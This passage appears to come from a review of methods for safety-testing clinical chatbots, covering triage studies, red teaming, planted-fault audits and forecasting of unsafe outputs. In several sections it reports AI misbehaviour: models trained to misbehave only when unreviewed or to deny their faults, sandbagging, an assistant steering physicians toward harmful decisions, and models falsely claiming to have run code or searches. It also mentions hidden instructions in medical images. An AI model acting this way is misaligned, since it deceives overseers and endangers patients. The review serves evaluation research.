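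Three physicians on the research team independently set the correct answers on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct for half the vignettes. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.90), probably in part because all three used guidelines that one of them had compiled.

The 16 variations are useful for comparisons, such as the finding that misleading comments raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3% in borderline cases. They add much less to an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the 64 emergency responses cover only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, which gives the headline rate of 51.6%. In a supplementary test of stroke,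 anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. Pooled, the two tests give a rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 51.6% nor 17% is an estimate of the failure rate among real emergencies, because nobody matched the mix of conditions to the patients who use the product. The asthma result is more useful because the failure recurred across nearly every variation, though it depends on an answer key that another physician has disputed.

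The vignettes are in the first person, but half of them contain vital signs or laboratory values that few patients could supply. The prompt also required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question the realism of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case in particular, because someone with known type 1 diabetes would usually have a glucose reading. They argue that a patient without a reading would more realistically be someone not yet diagnosed, for whom the right advice might differ.

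More broadly, OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that the test was, if anything, lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as an Oxford trial had found. Both arguments are reasonable, since real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly, but a chatbot that asks questions may recover what they left out. OpenAI could examine which effect is larger by comparing a de-identified sample of its users' conversations with the 60 vignettes.

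### What happened when others repeated the test

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, the failure rate changed with the answer format. The table compares those results with ChatGPT Health's and adds a fourth format. All figures come from the same four emergency vignettes. "Basic" means a white male patient with no misleading comment or obstacle to care.

| System | Format | Emergencies under-triaged | Source |
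|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 variations | Original prompt, letter answer | 51.6% | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Health, basic variation | Original prompt, letter answer | 25% (1 of 4) | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Six other models, basic variation | Original prompt, letter answer | 17% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Six other models, basic variation | Original wording, free answer | 35% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
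| Six other models, basic variation | Patient's words, letter answer | 21% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Six other models, basic variation | Patient's words, free answer | 50% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |

The six models' 17% is best compared with ChatGPT Health's 25%, which is based on only four responses. Format made much less difference across all 60 vignettes, where the six models gave an acceptable answer between 78.7% and 84.4% of the time. When the models responded freely to patients' own words, 60% of their answers gave advice that depended on information the models didn't have, such as a glucose reading.

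Natural messages don't reliably raise or lower the failure rate. In an earlier experiment with their own 17 scenarios, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that five models did better with natural messages and free answers (70.1% correct) than with the exam-style format (63.6%). They concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim when the original vignettes gave the opposite result. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then tested three small open models on the 60 vignettes. With patients' own words, free answers raised accuracy by 16.7 points for one of Google's Gemma models and lowered it by 10 points for a larger one. They also lowered it by 6.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen, but that difference could easily be chance.

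Two other studies suggest that the format is not the whole explanation. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a product for physicians. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, so the benchmark does not produce ChatGPT Health's failure rate in every product. In the psychiatric triage study, chatbots recommended immediate care in 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose a category and 96.2% when they could answer in a sentence. Those cases may have been less sensitive to format, or the models may have been better at recognising them.

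None of these studies tested ChatGPT Health itself with free answers or follow-up questions, so they don't show whether it would do better in an ordinary conversation. Newer models still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the number of under-triaged responses to high-risk respiratory cases ranged from 4 of 50 for ChatGPT-5.5 to 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1.

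### Harms missing from the list

The ChatGPT Health test also revealed a fault that scoring only the urgency of the advice would not have detected. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. In all 32 responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the answer key accepted. But a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version with symptoms only and in none of the 16 responses to the version that added normal laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Across all seven scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes.

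*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that studies comparing automated and human attackers measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that the developers chose. Several of these studies have found that automated attackers discover more vulnerabilities, and some readers conclude that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. According to Gaikwad, however, a better attacker will find more failures on the list but won't notice that a harm is missing from it. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

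To test whether English-language evaluations miss failures, Gaikwad machine-translated harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave the English and translated requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and used a small judge model to classify the replies. The judge classified none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages.

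The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but errors by the judge could explain it. Wrongly flagging about 9% of safe replies in the five other languages would be enough to produce the result, and nobody who spoke those languages checked the judge's labels. Gaikwad also excluded 25 copyright requests from the reported results. This was reasonable because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. However, those requests did draw unsafe replies in English, so the zero reported for English depends on excluding them.

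Gaikwad translated harms already on the list, so even if every label is correct, the experiment supports only the claim that tests in one language can miss failures in another. It doesn't show that any harm was missing from the list. Better evidence of missing harms would come from people who know the setting. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts. Its results showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

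Gaikwad's argument is almost true by definition when a judge counts only listed harms. It is less certain when attackers can look for any harm, because a language model might suggest some of the missing ones if asked. He accepts that his argument would fail if automated attackers given an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. A clinical team could test this on a small scale by giving outside reviewers and an automated attacker the same grid and counting the valid new harms each adds.

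### When an unlikely scenario still matters

An unlikely scenario can still expose a serious fault if more ordinary messages trigger the same fault. A team can check this by removing the unusual elements one at a time. Suppose a chatbot approves a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner for a tester who claims to have invented the drug. The team could ask again as a tired ward doctor, then as a relative who has misread a label. If the chatbot still approves the dose, the original prompt has led the team to a vulnerability. If it approves the dose only for the supposed inventor, few patients are likely to encounter the fault.

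Deliberate attacks need a different standard. Hidden instructions in a medical image wouldn't appear in ordinary care, but an attacker might plant them to sabotage a hospital's system. That scenario is realistic if the attacker could get the image into the system. Other scenarios are poor tests of clinical safety under any standard. If a tester masks the words that a diagnosis depends on, for example, a wrong diagnosis is weak evidence of how the model would treat a patient.

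A team that confirms the overdose fault can report that it exists and how often it recurs in that scenario. To estimate how often it would cause failures in use, the team also needs to know how often the scenario arises:

failures by this route = share of conversations in which the scenario arises × failure rate when it does

Red teaming measures only how often a chatbot fails in a given scenario, but conversation logs can sometimes put an upper limit on how often that scenario occurs. If a team reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds none like the scenario, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the chatbot fails 40% of the time in that scenario, failures by this route would affect at most about 0.04% of conversations. In a service with a million conversations a month, that means between zero and about 400 failures a month. The limit doesn't cover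 other routes to the same fault, and it could be too low if attackers learn the trick after the team has sampled the logs.

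## Testing a framework on systems with known faults

A framework can have realistic scenarios and consistent scoring and still miss a fault. Nobody can measure how often this happens with an ordinary chatbot, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Investigators can instead plant a known fault in one copy of a system, leave another copy unchanged, and check whether the framework can tell them apart.

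None of the clinical frameworks discussed so far has a published test of this kind that covers its whole procedure. Most published tests come from research on AI alignment, which studies whether models behave as their developers intend. Researchers in that field have planted faults such as flattery and secret political loyalties, but a clinical team could use the same design.

### Building the matched systems

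Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a framework finds faults in an assistant for surgical patients. An engineer makes 20 copies of the assistant, each with a different defect, and a clean counterpart for each. Someone else shuffles the 40 copies and numbers them. The red team runs the framework on every copy without knowing how many are faulty or what the defects are. For each copy, the team either passes it or reports a specific fault, and clinicians outside the team decide whether the report matches the planted defect. Reporting the wrong fault in a faulty copy counts as a miss.

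| | Faulty copies | Clean copies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework reports the planted fault (or, for clean copies, any fault) | 15 | 3 |
| Framework misses the fault or passes the copy | 5 | 17 |

Sensitivity is 15 of 20, or 75%, and specificity is 17 of 20, or 85%. Even with 40 systems the estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 51% to 91% for sensitivity and 62% to 97% for specificity.

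The easiest way to plant a fault is to give the model a hidden instruction, such as to leave out warnings about blood thinners. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used hidden instructions to test the tool of the same name, which writes and scores conversations that might reveal a chosen behaviour. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, builds the fault into the model itself but can damage its other abilities.

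In the closest clinical example, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to have one of three biases. The models were trained to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers tested each bias on two sets of medical exam questions that differed only in whether the relevant feature, such as the patient's race, appeared. A bias has been planted successfully if the model gives the biased answer often when the feature is present and rarely when it is absent. Without the questions that omit the feature, a model that gave everyone low doses would appear to be racially biased.

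Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate biased answers lost more medical knowledge than models trained to compare a preferred answer with a rejected one. A red team might notice that such a model is worse at medicine and then find the bias by chance. Blending the biased model with the original restored some of the lost knowledge. For one age-biased model, keeping 80% of the change from training left the bias as strong as before, but keeping 60% or less made it too weak to count as successfully planted.

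The clean copies need to be built as carefully as the faulty ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They also trained a clean counterpart for each, which behaved well whatever the instructions. Both models in each pair were fine-tuned, so signs of fine-tuning alone would not identify the faulty one.

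A supposedly clean copy may also have the fault already. Bloom separated faulty from ordinary models for nine of ten behaviours, all except self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to. Evaluators should therefore read the conversations behind every apparent false alarm before counting it against the framework.

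A test needs to include copies of the system without the known faults, because a suspicious red team can find fault with any system. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors initially classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate error rates.

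### Choosing the faults

The faults should suit the framework's intended use, and someone outside its development team should choose them, because developers would tend to plant the faults they had already thought to look for. For the surgical assistant, an outside anaesthetist and a ward nurse might suggest wrong fasting times for patients with diabetes, or a failure to recognise wound infections when the patient writes in Spanish. Another fault might be that after ten messages the assistant stops recommending a call to the ward, which a framework that tests only short conversations could not detect.

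Some faults are much easier to find than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, try to identify them by chatting with each version. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An average over many faults depends on which faults are included, so a validation team should also report the result for each fault.

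The strength of a fault also matters, because a few scenarios can easily miss a fault that rarely appears. Planting the same fault at several strengths would show how rarely it can appear before the framework starts to miss it.

### Detection rates so far

Published results vary widely, mostly because the auditors had different amounts of help. Some come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes automated auditors the company built in 2025.

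| Test | What the auditor had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Tell faulty from ordinary models, given a description of the fault | 9 of 10 pairs |
| Anthropic, evaluation agent | Tell faulty from ordinary models, given a description of the fault | 88% of runs |
| Anthropic, red-teaming agent | Find faults without a description | 7 of 10 faults |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Name the fault without a description, with ten guesses | 35.5% of runs |
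| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | Name the fault without a description, with ten guesses | 58.0% of runs |
| Kane and colleagues, ten prompting methods | Provoke a known fault without knowing its trigger | No clear separation in 5 pairs |

Auditors generally did well when they knew what to look for. A clinical framework has the same advantage when its rubric lists the planted harm, so a high detection rate for listed harms doesn't show that it would find an unlisted one. Knowing the harm isn't always enough to detect it. Kane and colleagues drew 100 responses from each model with each prompting method, but the faulty models misbehaved no more often than the clean ones because none of the prompts supplied the trigger. In a clinical system the trigger might be a patient's age or language, and a framework that didn't test patients of that age or language would miss the fault for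 the same reason.

The results for auditors without a description need qualification. A person had to review the many transcripts that Anthropic's red-teaming agent produced, so the agent did not reach 7 of 10 unaided. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor was told that every model had a planted fault and was not penalized for wrong guesses, so the 35.5% and 58.0% rates do not measure false alarms. The rates also include 12 models that the team had used to refine its tools, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are. But the auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one may do better.

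The chat-only figure is the most relevant to a hospital testing a commercial chatbot, because the best extra tool made the tested model continue text outside the usual chat format, which a hospital often can't do with a finished product.

Wang and colleagues audited 163 biased clinical models. Their auditor saw ten of a model's biased answers, questioned the model further, and then described the bias. It did best on race, worse on sex and worst on age. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the bias appeared in the model's explanations of its answers. A framework that relies on explanations is therefore likely to miss a bias that doesn't appear in them. Changing only the patient's race or age and comparing the answers would test for the bias directly. Every model in the audit was biased, so the study can't provide a false alarm rate.

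### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues raise it themselves. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Anthropic also warns that the behaviours its researchers planted may not resemble those of real models.

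Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny their faults, whereas a chatbot with an accidental gap in its knowledge of drug doses would have had no such training. How they planted and concealed the faults greatly affected the auditor's success. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

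Making the faulty models more realistic does not consistently make their faults easier or harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' audit, models with a racial bias mentioned it more often in their reasoning if they had kept more of their medical knowledge. But among models with a bias about sex, those that had kept more of their conversational ability showed less sign of the bias in a readout of their internal activity. It is therefore hard to estimate the detection rate for natural faults, even roughly, from the rate for planted ones.

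Natural faults can provide a partial check. In their own method, Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and see how quickly it learns. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. The method separated all five of their planted pairs. They then tried it on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Fine-tuning 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% of the level of false claims that full fine-tuning did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that other researchers had not found in Qwen after an extensive search. The comparison depends on that search, because nobody can be certain that a natural system is free of a fault.

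A clinical developer could supply better natural pairs from its own records. If it has corrected a real fault and changed little else, the versions before and after the correction form a matched pair. A red team that doesn't know about the correction could test both. Such pairs would be few and limited to faults that someone had already noticed, so they would work best as an addition to planted faults.

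Failing to find planted faults is more informative than finding them. A framework that misses a crude, frequent fault is unlikely to find a subtle one, but finding every crude fault doesn't guarantee finding subtle ones.

### How much a clean result proves

Sensitivity and specificity also determine how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, works this out. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by this factor, called the likelihood ratio:

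likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a clean result lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds, so a factor of nine is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a procedure informative, because the procedure may succeed against nearly every system, safe or unsafe.

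In a planted-fault study, q₁ is the framework's sensitivity and q₀ is its false alarm rate. The hospital's framework above had a sensitivity of 75% and a false alarm rate of 15%, so its clean result has a ratio of 0.25/0.85, or 0.29. That would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to about 23%. Kaur's 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, so a team using the formula has to measure its own rates. The formula will exaggerate the evidence if the real system behaves better when it recognises a test, or if its faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

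Repeating the procedure adds evidence only if the repetitions are independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur would count a second trial only if a different operator, or a fresh automated run, started again with no knowledge of the first. Even then, the trials may not be independent. Suppose a framework has a sensitivity of 90% because it always detects nine kinds of fault and never detects a tenth. If all ten are equally likely, a second clean run leaves the chance of a fault at about 11%, whereas the formula gives about 1%.

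The same reasoning applies to a fixed set of prompts, where each prompt is a trial. Suppose 520 prompts produce no failures, and the question is whether the system fails 0.1% of the time or 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A system with the higher failure rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would do so 77% of the time. Since either system would probably pass them all, a result with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

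Higher failure rates take far fewer prompts to rule out. A system that fails on 1% of prompts has a slightly less than 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 prompts (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A clean run of 299 therefore lets a team exclude a 1% rate at the conventional 5% level, while excluding a 0.1% rate takes a clean run of about 3,000. A clean run of 299 does not mean there is a 5% chance that the rate is 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

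How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur calculates that the likelihood ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower one must fall to 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.1% and 0.05%.

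All these figures assume that the prompts are independent trials with the same chance of failure. Test sets often break this assumption because they contain many variations on a few cases, as in the ChatGPT Health study. A standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 prompts count as about 157 independent ones. A system that failed 1% of the time would pass that many independent prompts about 21% of the time. Kaur calls this substitution an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a result with no failures weaker evidence. The prompts must also resemble real use, or the limit on the failure rate applies only to the test.

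### Estimating what two red teams both missed

Planted faults show how well a framework finds the kinds of defects that investigators thought of. To estimate how many of a system's own faults remain unfound, two red teams can test it without communicating. Clinicians then confirm the faults and decide which ones appear in both reports. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, uses this overlap to estimate how many faults both teams missed, and it can also estimate how many harms are missing from a list.

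Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, its 30 faults imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 faults, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. The estimate is imprecise because the teams had only 12 faults in common. Even if every assumption holds, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130.

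The assumption most likely to fail is that every fault is equally easy to find. Two teams will usually both find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the system has 40 easy faults and 160 hard ones. The first team finds 60% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, or 24 + 16 = 40. The second finds 45% and 7.5%, or 18 + 12 = 30. If the teams work independently, they should share about 11 easy faults and one hard one, for the same overlap of 12. The formula again gives 100, but the system has 200 faults, and the teams have missed 142.

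The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on medicines and the other on suicide risk, their lists will have few faults in common, however many they find. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same fault. If the clinicians matched 15 faults instead of 12, it would fall to 80, and if they matched 9, it would rise to 133. The clinicians should therefore agree on rules for matching before they see the reports.

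Software researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s when they compared methods for finding confusing features in interfaces. In *Heuristic Walkthroughs* (1997), Andrew Sears scored evaluators' findings for thoroughness and validity. Thoroughness, which is equivalent to sensitivity, is the share of the real problems that evaluators found. Validity, in this narrow sense, is the share of their reported problems that were real. If the first red team had reported 50 faults and clinicians had confirmed 40, its validity would be 80%. Its thoroughness would be 40% if the total of 100 faults were right, but 20% if the system had 200.

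Evaluators of the same interface often find different problems. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The two red teams above share 12 of 58 faults, or 21%, which is within that range. A framework that relies on one small team may therefore give quite different results with another team, even if both are competent.

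### Clinicians as fault detectors

Clinical red teaming often relies on clinicians to notice when something is wrong. An October 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gives reason for caution. In a randomised experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, made decisions about anonymised cases from that field. Each physician worked with a helpful version of an AI assistant and a deliberately harmful one, without knowing that the versions differed.

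With the harmful assistant, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, while 21 did with the helpful assistant. The share of targeted decisions that were harmful rose from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of those 190 physicians, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about the harmful assistant. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

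A lack of complaints from users is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe. Even if physicians never complained about a sound assistant, silence from one physician misled by a harmful assistant would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, close to that of the 520 clean prompts. Reports from many physicians could be more useful. If ten misled physicians each independently had a 26% chance of noticing something, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. But a vague report that something seemed odd would help only if someone investigated it, and physicians may say the same of a sound assistant.

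The physicians were treating cases, not looking for faults, so a red team told to be suspicious would probably notice more. An accidental fault may also be easier to spot than deliberate deception. Still, the experiment supports checking clinicians' decisions, as Barrit and colleagues did, against answers that other experts have agreed on in advance, instead of asking clinicians whether the assistant seemed safe.

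Known errors can also be used to test the clinicians who judge a system. The Polaris evaluation, for example, could have included some calls with known errors and measured what share of them the clinicians caught. A hospital that treats a fault as low-risk because a doctor will check every answer should test its doctors the same way.

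## Testing whether scores predict behaviour with real users

Planted faults show what a framework can find. A hospital choosing a chatbot also needs to know whether the framework's scores have predictive validity, that is, whether chatbots that score better before release fail less often afterwards.

Testing predictive validity requires a prospective study, in which the team makes its predictions before the outcomes occur. The team first freezes the framework, including the scenarios, the rubric and the exact versions of the simulated user and judge model. It then scores several chatbots, or several versions of one, in the configuration patients will use. Before release, it registers dated predictions, along with the outcomes it will count, the period it will cover and the result that would count as failure. After release, clinicians who don't know which system they are judging or how it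 scored review a random sample of real conversations. The sample has to be random, not drawn from complaints, because the experiment with a deliberately harmful assistant showed that people often don't notice when they have been misled.

Freezing the framework is hard because developers keep improving their tools. OpenAI published forecasts of unwanted behaviour for GPT-5.5, but according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it later changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts with the later production rates. A team can avoid this by keeping the old version of the framework to measure the outcomes, even if a better version exists by then.

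### Outputs, decisions and harm

A framework's score might predict unsafe outputs, unsafe decisions or patient harm. If a chatbot tells a woman with a blood clot in her lung to rest at home, that is an unsafe output. If she stays at home because of it, she has made an unsafe decision, and if the clot then injures or kills her, the result is patient harm. An unsafe output doesn't always lead to an unsafe decision, since she might ignore the advice and go to hospital. She might also make an unsafe decision after a better chatbot gives her correct advice, if she misreads it and stays at home. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar distinction between first-order effects, meaning a system's immediate outputs, and the second-order effects that follow when people use it.

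Drug researchers have long dealt with this problem when they use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as strokes. The best-known example of a misleading one comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients on placebo.

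In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates, which requires, roughly, that a treatment's whole effect on the outcome pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs failed because they also provoked dangerous rhythms of their own. A change to a chatbot can fail in the same way. For example, adding a long warning to every reply might reduce unsafe outputs but also lead users to stop reading before they reach the advice.

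The better evidence comes from making several changes to a system and testing, for each one, whether a fall in unsafe outputs brought a fall in unsafe decisions. It is not enough that the two tend to occur together, because irregular heartbeats and death did too.

Users' decisions are much easier to study than patient harm, which is too rare for most validation studies to measure. If 1 in 10,000 users came to harm and a safer version halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

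### The Oxford trial

The largest such study of the general public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which health service they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

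Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

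| Group | Model alone: right service | Model alone: relevant condition | Relevant condition came up in users' chats | Relevant conditions each user named (95% interval for the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. Users also failed to pick out the chatbots' correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better.

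The table also shows how a surrogate measure can mislead. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of chats, so a framework that scored only the transcripts on this measure would have ranked it first, even though its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that better transcripts mean better decisions.

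Bean and colleagues then tested two common substitutes for human users. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the scores of people using the same models in all 30 pairings of model and scenario when the task was to name conditions, and in 26 of 30 when it was to choose a service. In several pairings, the exam score was above 80% and the human score below 20%. Some of the exam scores are very rough because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain.

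The second substitute was a simulated user, with GPT-4o playing the patient. Simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 pairings either all ten chose the right service or none did.

If simulated users had predicted human results perfectly, people would also have scored 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated users scored 10 points higher, giving a slope of 1. For choosing a service, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation was not useful for predicting which scenarios people would find hard.

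This casts doubt on frameworks built on simulated users, such as VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL, but doesn't refute them, because they score what the chatbot writes, whereas the trial scored what the user decided. Bean and colleagues also added the comparisons with exam questions and simulated users after registering the trial, and had only ten scenarios per model. Their participants were not ill, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with people can show whether that closes the gap.

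### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how often new models would produce unsafe outputs with how often they did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model labels these replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the share it flags is compared with the forecast.

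The simulation is an alternative to red teaming, but the study also tested something close to a red-teaming score. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over three successive releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, there were 13 cases in which the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the direction in 7 of them and the simulation in 12. In three of the six cases the challenging prompts missed, they showed no change between models because no model had produced any extremist content on them. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap, with the challenging prompts correct in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10.

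The self-harm results show why a score on challenging prompts can't simply be converted into a rate of unsafe replies in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe replies to the challenging prompts fell from 4.7% to 1.3%, a drop of 72%. In real traffic they fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies, a drop of 26%, which could be due to chance because there were so few cases. The rate on the challenging prompts was about 940 times the rate in real traffic for GPT-5.2 and about 350 times for GPT-5.4.

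The most complete test covered 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5.4. The table shows the three categories closest to clinical work and the category with the largest error, "calculator hacking". In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
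|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In all four rows, the previous model's rate was a better guide than the simulation's forecast. Across all 20 categories, the forecast was better in 11, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecast was better in 8 of those. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them.

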